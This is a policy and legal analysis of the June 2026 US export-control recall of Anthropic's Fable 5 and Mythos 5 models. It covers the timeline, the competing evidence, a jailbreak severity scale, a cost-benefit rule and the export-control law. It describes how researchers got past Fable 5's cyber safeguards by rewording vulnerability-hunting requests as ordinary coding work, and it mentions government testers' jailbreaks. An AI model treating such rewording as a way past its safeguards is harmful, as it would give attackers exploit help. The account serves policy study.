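# Government recall and restriction of frontier AI models: powers, procedure and the case for a stable framework

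## What a recall of an AI model is, and the first case

A recall of an AI model is a government order that takes a model already in use away from all its users, or a withdrawal that such an order forces on its developer. The first clear case came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two new models from the San Francisco company Anthropic. Anthropic switched both off worldwide the same evening, and the controls stayed in place for 18 days. Both were frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

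The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, as Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A legal guide, National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known American use of those powers against a particular frontier model. Both claims concern only American export controls, so other countries may have issued earlier orders of other kinds.

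The word "recall" comes from physical products such as cars, which owners bring in for the maker to repair or take back. When a government recalls an AI model, most users have nothing to return because they only had a connection to it. Anthropic used the word when it objected to "recalling a commercial model", and commentators took it up, as in the title of Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The order itself was a licence requirement.

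### What a government can switch off

A model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training. A model is hosted if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud company's. The user sends a prompt over the internet, and the server runs it through the weights and returns an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. To switch the model off, the developer only has to make the servers refuse requests for it.

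This can happen within hours. On the evening of 12 June the programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time, but at 9:59 the script got an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it received the order at 5:21 p.m., so the cut-off took four hours and 38 minutes, at least for this user.

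Anthropic did need help from others, because it also sold Fable 5 through cloud companies and customers had built the model into their own software. Amazon Web Services confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in every region, according to a Reuters report cited in The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic's Fable 5. Here's why*. The guide in National Law Review advised companies to search their internal tools, model aliases and fallback settings for anything that still sent requests to Fable 5, since a program can call a model without any employee choosing to.

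Even after a complete shutdown, users keep the answers the model has already given them. With enough of these answers, they can train another model to imitate the first, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of distilling its models.

An open-weight model cannot be fully recalled, because anyone can download the weights and run them without a connection to the developer. A government can order the developer to take down the download page, but neither of them can reach the copies already downloaded or the modified versions people have built from them. The government can then only forbid certain people to use the model. The Department of Homeland Security did this in October 2026 with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* describes an order to civilian federal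 agencies to remove the company's products and applications that incorporate its models, and to stop buying them. The order does not cover private computers.

A recall in the full sense works only against hosted models. The June case was an easy one because it involved two hosted models from one American company, which complied within hours.

### Recall, restriction, refusal and withdrawal

A restriction leaves a model available but limits who may use it, where, or for what. As written, the June order was a restriction. It barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access without a licence, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. It did not bar access for American citizens. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off access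 for everyone.

An order that a company can obey only by withdrawing a model from everybody is in effect a recall, whatever its wording, so the definition has to include withdrawals that an order compels. The government's letter seems to have been such an order, though one could object that it asked only for a partial shutdown and that Anthropic chose the blanket one. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and even an hour of continued service would have meant serving foreign users without a licence. A recall that the government means to be temporary is a suspension. The letter applied "until further notice", which leaves unclear whether this recall was meant to be temporary, though officials soon said that they wanted Fable 5 back on the market.

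Unlike a recall, a refusal to allow release comes before the public has the model. It hurts the developer, but no hospital or software firm has yet come to rely on the product. In June 2026 the US government had no general power to refuse release. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary framework for agencies to inspect frontier models before release but did not let them block one, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. Even so, after the order an administration official said that any model at Mythos level or above would need to go through the administration first, as reported in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 to partners whom the government had approved, at the administration's request but without an order. *Anthropic's Mythos 5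 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes this as a decision under pressure.

A company can also hold back or withdraw a model on its own judgment. Wingrove and Metz recount that in April 2026 Anthropic held back its first Mythos model, a forerunner of Mythos 5, sharing it with only a limited group of companies and institutions. Anthropic warned that the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities made wider distribution too risky. A company can reverse its own decision at any time, but if it is under a government order it needs the government's permission, though it can challenge the order in court.

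Official requests make this distinction less clear. According to the government, officials first asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or pull it, and used export controls only after the company refused. If Anthropic had agreed to pull it, users would still have lost the model, but a judge would have had no order to review.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable 5 concerned its safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving dangerous help. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and gave a small number of trusted partners access to it, with fewer safeguards, for defensive work. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else, and the case for selling it to the public depended entirely on its extra safeguards.

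Some of those layers are inside the model, which Anthropic trained to decline dangerous requests. Others are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. When a classifier blocked a request about cybersecurity or biology, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described this arrangement on the day of release. Other layers work afterwards, and for these Anthropic kept customer data for 30 days so that it could look for patterns of misuse.

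Much security work looks the same whether a defender or an attacker does it. A request to build a chain of software exploits is clearly harmful, but a request to find flaws in code could come from either side. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block both, and added what it calls a safety margin by also blocking requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin catches more attackers but annoys more programmers, and Anthropic acknowledges that many users complained.

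A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they reach:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer from within the safety margin, or at worst from the ambiguous zone next to it.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

Knowing only that someone has jailbroken a model therefore tells us little about the danger. Jailbreaks are also common. In covert tests in spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, spending less than 12 hours on each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Anthropic has an interest in its own severity scale, which puts the Fable 5 finding in the mildest category. The company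 also concedes that the industry has no agreed standard for severity and that governments have none for when to act.

### June 2026, day by day

At the start of June 2026, Anthropic still kept Mythos from the general public. About 200 firms had access through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for cyber defence.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the general public (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). It released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners the same day. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and that the government had not objected. Federal agencies had been experimenting with the model, however, and several officials had raised concerns about what it could do to critical infrastructure such as the financial system.

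Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of 11 June about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. How much danger the report demonstrated is still disputed.

Officials then spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source says that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without further detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its central demand was a licence for any export or transfer of the models "to any destination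 worldwide" or to any foreign person, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick cited export-control law but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic said it would comply, but that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A day later, David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest public statement of the government's side. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote on X that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly".

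Talks began at once, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which lifted the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained restricted, so for four days the listed organisations could use the more dangerous version while nobody could use the one with stronger safeguards. That order makes sense if officials were worried about how many people could try to get past the safeguards.

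On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. In export control, diversion risk is the chance that a product ends up with someone who should not have it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear why the department had changed its position. Anthropic pointed to a new classifier. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days from the first letter to the last. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, first on its own platforms and then through the cloud companies.

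A second dispute, easily confused with this one, was going on at the same time. In February 2026 President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department had moved to label the company a supply-chain risk after a disagreement over autonomous weapons and surveillance. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, Harris and Cho list those measures separately from the export controls. The measures limited what the government and its contractors could buy but did not affect the public's access to Claude.

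### What an intervention has to settle

An official first has to establish the danger by finding out what the model can do once someone gets past its safeguards and whether the same person could do it with another model. The official also has to establish who checks the answer. In June the starting point was one company's findings about another company's product.

Recalls also differ in their legal basis. Commerce used export controls, which cover goods and technology that leave the country, and it is uncertain whether a chatbot's reply counts as an export. Other American statutes might also work, or officials might get the same result with a phone call that has no statutory basis. The European Union and other governments have their own powers. Another difference is who must agree before the order is issued. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the June controls had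 gone through no interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026).

Once the government has the power to act, it has to choose a measure and make it work. Could a narrower order have dealt with the Fable 5 problem, and how much time does a company need to comply with an order? Someone also has to decide how the measure ends, including whether a court can lift it or only the department that imposed it, and what the developer must show to get its model back.

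The remaining questions about the rules are how developers and their customers are harmed when nobody can predict the next order, how much of the procedure regulators have used for decades to recall cars, aircraft and medical devices would carry over to a model, and what a law would have to contain. California's Government Operations Agency partly answered the last question on 16 November 2026, in a proposal that UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises. The proposal would let state officials halt a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. They would have to use the least restrictive means that would work, a judge would review the order, and the order would end once the danger had passed. The state legislature would have to pass the proposal before officials could use these powers.

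## Establishing whether the danger justifies intervention

Before ordering a model out of use, an official needs to find out four things:

- what the model now does for an attacker who gets past its safeguards
- whether other available models would do the same
- how many people are able to exploit the weakness
- how much of the harm a shutdown would prevent.

Regulators of cars, aircraft and medical devices have evidence standards for deciding when to intervene. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* concluded in June 2026 that the United States had no clear answer on what evidence should trigger an intervention for AI models. The dispute over Fable 5 is still useful to examine because outsiders can check some of each side's claims.

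### What the Amazon researchers did

The fullest public description of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked for an opinion on it. According to her Luta Security post, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers took open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities, added new code with deliberate flaws, and gave both to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied when the researchers reworded the request as ordinary programming work. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that test whether a patch works.

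Anthropic's own account is slightly less favourable to the company. On 30 June it said that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the worry centred on such "proofs of concept". Defenders write them to confirm that a flaw is real, but an attacker can use one as a starting point. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could also use the patching process to look for weaknesses in code.

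Moussouris may be biased, since Anthropic chose her and she publicly opposed the export controls. But she told The Atlantic that Anthropic is not paying her, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department itself. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, had seen nobody claim that she was lying or mistaken. That is weak support, since she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Amazon and the government could both have contradicted her, though, so her description of the method is probably right. Whether she is also right that the behaviour is harmless depends on what other models can do.

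### The government's account

David Sacks's post on X is a second-hand account, which he presented as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks added that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that the order had nothing to do with the company's earlier quarrels with the administration.

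A senior official went further and claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

If that were true, the case for intervening would be strong. According to the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the two models, Mythos 5 far outperforms Opus 4.8 in tests of skills such as exploit development. Fable 5 performs only about as well as Opus 4.8 on the same tests, because when its classifiers block a cyber request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* concludes that if people can easily get past those safeguards, Fable could pose risks large enough to prompt government intervention if they came from another technology.

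Nobody has published evidence that the workaround gave access to Mythos's full abilities, and Anthropic denies that it did. Patches and test scripts for mostly known flaws fall well short of an autonomous attack.

The government has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the official's claim. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the Amazon report convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to dangerous capabilities were imminent. On this view, the small breach mattered mainly because it suggested that a larger one was near.

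Some independent evidence supports this. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The institute also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and within days it had extended the technique to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic still maintained on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably classed this one as narrower.

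The obvious objection is that GPT-5.5 had done no better and stayed on the market. An administration official answered this by telling Axios that other models did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. That position is coherent, because weak safeguards matter more when the model is more dangerous.

The government's claim that Anthropic refused to fix the problem is also unconfirmed, and a source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused. Semafor reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. This suspicion is unconfirmed too, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it when they discussed the jailbreak. The suspicion would at least explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose few trusted users had little need of a jailbreak. But it is a different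 danger from the one in the Amazon report, and an official would need different evidence for it, such as access logs.

### What other models can do

Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by giving the same material to other models. It found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the single exploit demonstration could produce it, including Haiku 4.5, which is less capable than Fable. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

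Several outsiders broadly agree. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, spoke to technical staff involved in the dispute and told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. He also organised an open letter against the controls, which nearly 150 security leaders signed. Kahn reports that the signatories accepted that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and building exploits, but denied that they are "uniquely good" and named GPT-5.5 and Kimi among the models that could do similar reviews. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* that the government should expect similar things from OpenAI's and Google's models.

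I would put much more weight on the signatories' view of the general point than of the specific one. They know what current models can do with code, but most of them had not read the Amazon report, and no outside laboratory appears to have published a replication of Anthropic's tests.

The flaws in the Amazon report were easy enough for weak models to find, so the comparison cannot distinguish a strong model from a weak one. It shows that Fable 5 gave no special help with those flaws, but not what it would have done with harder tasks. A tester could find out by choosing tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 cannot, then trying them on Fable 5 with the same bypass. If Fable 5 succeeded, the senior official would have been right, while failure would mean that the classifiers were still protecting the capabilities that matter. Anthropic's account of 30 June contains no such result, and the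 government has not published one.

### What the government's own testers found

The Commerce Department could have run that experiment through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its body for testing AI models. CAISI seems to have examined Fable 5 both before and after the order.

According to Anthropic, its own teams, the US government, UK AISI and private firms spent a total of thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. People close to the matter told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved it days before its release. CAISI is the most likely of those agencies. The approval must have been informal, since no law required one.

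Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers later tested both the original safeguards and the improved classifier, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, one part of the Commerce Department thought highly of the original safeguards, while another had acted because it thought them too weak. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said only that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear which changes had met the department's concerns.

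CAISI could not settle the matter in public. Days after the executive order of 2 June, administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among those officials. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House had removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

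Future evidence may be even harder to check. The executive order tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capability of advanced models (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). The government has good reason to keep a working attack method secret, but much less reason to withhold a finding on whether other models can do the same thing. CAISI may yet recover some of its role. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* cites a Financial Times report that CAISI and the NSA would help set and monitor the standards for approving models.

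### Scoring a jailbreak

When it announced Fable's return, Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
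- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

A fuller draft followed within days, and *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) described it on 3 July. In it, Anthropic calls the result Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) and sets five levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. Scorers add up the four criteria to get a provisional level, which they may raise if it understates the danger but may not lower. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

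Suppose a prompt spreads on social media that gets a model to explain a common database flaw. The prompt would score high on ease and discoverability, because anyone can find it and it works the first time. But free models and textbooks explain the flaw just as well, so the prompt's capability gain is zero and it is rated CJS-0.

Suppose a specialist spends four months on a technique that makes a model find one unknown, critical flaw in software that most banks run. No other model can find it, and the specialist tells only the developer. Capability gain gets the top score of 4, but breadth and discoverability both get 0, and ease is low because the technique takes expert prompting and many attempts. The total is modest for such a dangerous result, but the draft gives a flaw of this kind as an example of when to use the power to raise the level. A cautious scorer would probably settle on CJS-3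 or CJS-4.

On Anthropic's test results, the Amazon technique has no capability gain and belongs at CJS-0. On the senior official's account, it would score near the top on capability gain and breadth, and because it was also simple and the press had described it by 15 June, it would rate at or near CJS-4. The scheme does not establish which account is true, but it reduces a quarrel about seriousness and trust to one thing a laboratory can measure, the technique's capability gain.

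The draft makes no provision for an independent scorer, and a developer that scores its own product has a reason to find no capability gain. The baseline for measuring that gain also changes as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Comparing a model with existing tools is the right way to decide about that model, but it works badly for a whole industry. If five models all give attackers the same dangerous help, each developer can argue that its model adds nothing to what the other four provide. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market".

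A severity score also leaves out the harm a shutdown would cause. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the CJS proposal with the systems that security teams have used for two decades to rate software flaws. Those teams still have to decide whether to take a vulnerable system offline, and an official with a CJS score would still have to decide whether to shut down a model.

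### Weighing a shutdown against its cost

A simple rule covers that decision. Suspend the model when

*p × H × s > C*

where *p* is the probability that the weakness creates real added danger, beyond what attackers can already do with other tools; *H* is the harm per day if it does; *s* is the share of that harm a shutdown would prevent; and *C* is the cost of the shutdown per day. The number of people who can exploit the weakness enters through *H*. The share *s* is below one because some attackers will already have the answers they wanted, or will reach the same result more slowly by other means.

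Suppose, using invented numbers, that *H* is $200 million, *s* is 60% and *C* is $30 million. If the danger is real, a shutdown prevents $120 million of harm a day, so it is worth its cost when *p* is above 25%. If *p* is 10%, the expected benefit is $12 million a day and the model should stay on. If *p* is 30%, the expected benefit is $36 million a day and the model should be shut down.

Now suppose a repair takes 20 days and three days of tests would show for certain whether the danger is real. The table gives the expected gain from each course of action, compared with leaving the model on throughout.

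| Course of action | *p* = 10% | *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend for all 20 days without testing | −$360 million | +$120 million |
| Keep the model on during tests, then suspend only if the danger is real | +$153 million | +$459 million |
| Suspend during tests, then restore the model unless the danger is real | +$99 million | +$477 million |

Whether to test matters far more than whether to suspend the model for the first three days. At *p* = 30%, suspending and testing is worth $357 million more than suspending without testing. Keeping the model on during the tests would reduce that gain by only $18 million. Even imperfect tests are well worth running. If they catch 90% of real dangers and raise a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases, the gain from testing first at *p* = 10% falls from $153 million to about $92 million.

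### Acting first and checking later

Officials might reply that this is too relaxed when the possible harm is severe. An attack on a power grid or a payment system could do more damage in a day than a shutdown would in a year. Officials can also lift a suspension later, but nobody can undo an attack.

The rule supports them up to a point. If *H* rises to $5 billion a day and *p* falls to 2%, the expected benefit of a shutdown is $60 million a day, twice its cost, so the official should suspend the model at once even though the alarm is probably false. If a day of tests then finds that other models give the same help, and *p* falls to 0.1%, the benefit drops to $3 million a day and the official should restore the model. Severe harm can therefore justify acting before the tests, but the official still has to run them and act on the results.

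The reply also needs a limit on what counts as a severe possibility. Every frontier model has jailbreaks, and someone can always describe an unlikely catastrophe that one might cause. If that were enough to justify suspension, the government would have to suspend every frontier model, which is close to Anthropic's complaint about the June order. A reasonable limit is to require a plausible route from the demonstrated weakness to the harm officials fear. In June, that route would have involved the harder tasks that nobody is known to have tested.

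A shutdown can also cause severe harm. The open letter argued that taking the best tools away from defenders is dangerous while adversaries are advancing. A flaw that a hospital would have found and patched with Fable may stay open to an attacker who uses another tool. Those losses belong in *C* and can be as irreversible as the attacks a shutdown prevents.

The June order came less than a day after Amazon's call to officials. Given what officials say they believed, suspending Fable 5 over that weekend is defensible. But a first comparison with other models did not take long. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said it had already checked the findings against other public models, including GPT-5.5. The government had reason not to rely on the company's word, but CAISI could probably have repeated the comparison within a few days. The harder tests would have taken longer. Unless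 those tests revealed something that remains secret, it is difficult to justify keeping Fable 5 offline for 18 days on the basis of the Amazon report.

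## Export controls as a power to shut off a model

Officials needed legal authority to act against Fable 5, however dangerous it was. Congress had passed no law on recalling AI models, so the Commerce Department used its power over exports. That power applies more easily to computer chips than to a chatbot, because Anthropic's users receive answers and never the model itself. The legality of the June order therefore depends largely on whether a company exports something when its servers answer a foreigner's prompt.

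### From the export statute to a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the President broad authority over exports of products with both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export statutes, it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and "technology".

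Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the blueprint for a jet engine. An American firm that emails a controlled blueprint to Brazil has exported it. Showing the blueprint to a Brazilian engineer in the firm's California office is also an export, because the EAR treat releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Foreign persons include employees on temporary work visas, but not U.S. citizens or lawful permanent residents.

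Companies can usually check a published list to see which items need a licence for which countries. With an is-informed letter, BIS instead tells one company privately that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China when a particular buyer might be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. Public restrictions have often followed. In these sales, it was clear what was being exported and who was receiving it.

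The June letter covered sending the two models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to foreign persons on American soil, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the terms. To get from there to a licence requirement for a chatbot's users, Commerce had to accept four propositions:

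1. An AI model is an item that the EAR cover.
2. A company exports the model when it lets a foreign person use it over the internet.
3. The risk to national security justifies a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country.
4. BIS can impose that requirement by letter.

Only the use of a letter had much precedent. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes Commerce's claims over both the model and access to it as novel, and finds no precedent for the worldwide scope.

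### The military-intelligence provision

One of the two provisions Lutnick cited for the order was section 744.22 of the EAR, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets the bureau require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. The section names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers a group that includes Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

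Some of the section fits the June order well. It applies to "any item subject to the EAR", so BIS does not have to put a model on the control list first. Officials need only a risk of diversion, not proof that a particular spy has an account. The section covers exports for a military-intelligence *user*, such as Russia's GRU, whatever the user does with the item. It also covers exports for a military-intelligence *use*, but that definition is limited to work on munitions and similar military items, so it might not cover a Russian unit using Fable 5 to break into a power company. Mayer Brown accepts that press reports about the models' offensive abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis.

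The worldwide scope is much harder to defend, because Lutnick required a licence for a Canadian accountant as well as for a GRU officer. The government's best answer is that an online service cannot tell them apart. The section covers listed users "wherever located", and a GRU officer can open an account from Toronto under a false name. Any order limited to a few countries would have that weakness. But the same officer could also borrow an American's account, which the June order did not formally restrict. And if the difficulty of checking identities were enough to justify a worldwide order, a provision about nine or ten countries would let BIS control any online service that a spy might find useful.

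The licensing rules also suggest that the drafters had suspicious transactions in mind rather than the whole foreign market for a product. Under section 744.22, BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. That makes sense for a sale that might end up with the GRU, but Anthropic would face the same presumption when applying for a licence to serve a Canadian hospital.

### The emerging-technology provision

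Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a part of ECRA that requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It also allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore expressly approved the use of a letter. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export-control expert told Reuters Commerce had never used the power before.

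The difficulty is that the Secretary's power covers only "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out how to identify it. Several departments, including Defense, Energy and State, must consider whether foreign countries are developing the same technology, whether a control would work, and how it would affect development at home. The process must also include a period for public notice and comment. Soon after the act passed, the law firm Akin Gump described this as an interagency, "regular order" process in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018). BIS later labelled technologies identified this way "Section 1758 technology", after the section's original number, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* explains.

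There is no public sign that frontier models went through this process before 12 June. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said the June controls had no interagency review, which makes it less likely that the models did, though he was speaking about the letter and the agencies could have identified them earlier. An "interim" control can come before a published regulation, but it must still concern a technology that the agencies have identified. The government could argue that interim controls exist for emergencies, when there is no time to finish an interagency study, but that policy, though sensible, does not fit the wording.

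The Secretary may not use section 4817 to control anything described in section 1702(b), a provision of sanctions law that protects "informational materials". Congress wrote this protection into section 4817 by cross-reference, although Harvard Law Review treats it as something that sanctions law has and export-control law lacks. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, argues in its suit over the June order that the protection applies. Whether a model or its answers are informational materials is an open question. Even if they are, the exception limits only controls under section 4817, so Commerce could still use the military-intelligence provision.

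Both provisions require an export. Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have meant to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and any use of the running model. The argument for treating each as an export is different.

### Controlling the weights

Export controls apply most clearly to a model's weights, as Rozenshtein argues, because anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. If Anthropic sent the weights of Mythos 5 to a laboratory in Beijing, few lawyers would deny that it had exported something.

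The government had already tried to control model weights directly through the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. The rule restricted exports of advanced chips and added certain model weights to the control list under the entry 4E091. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the entry only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), although commentators often describe the May 2025 announcement as a rescission. The entry was therefore still legally in effect in June 2026, but nobody was enforcing it. Lutnick did not cite it, and doing so would have been awkward because his own department had said that the rule would have stifled American innovation.

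Without a list entry, Commerce has to show that the weights meet the EAR's general definition of technology, meaning that they are needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not say which item. The definition does mention "models", but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996.

The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the version of a program that a machine runs and people cannot read. Model weights resemble object code in that respect. If a court treated them as object code, giving them to a foreign employee in California would not be a deemed export, although sending them abroad would still be an export. BIS avoided this problem in 2025 by listing weights as technology.

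A licence requirement for the weights would have done almost nothing about the Fable 5 jailbreak, because the people using it neither had nor needed a copy of the weights. The requirement would have affected any copies bound for data centres abroad and, if the weights count as technology under the export rules, Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that this could have shut out some of the researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

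### Controlling dangerous answers

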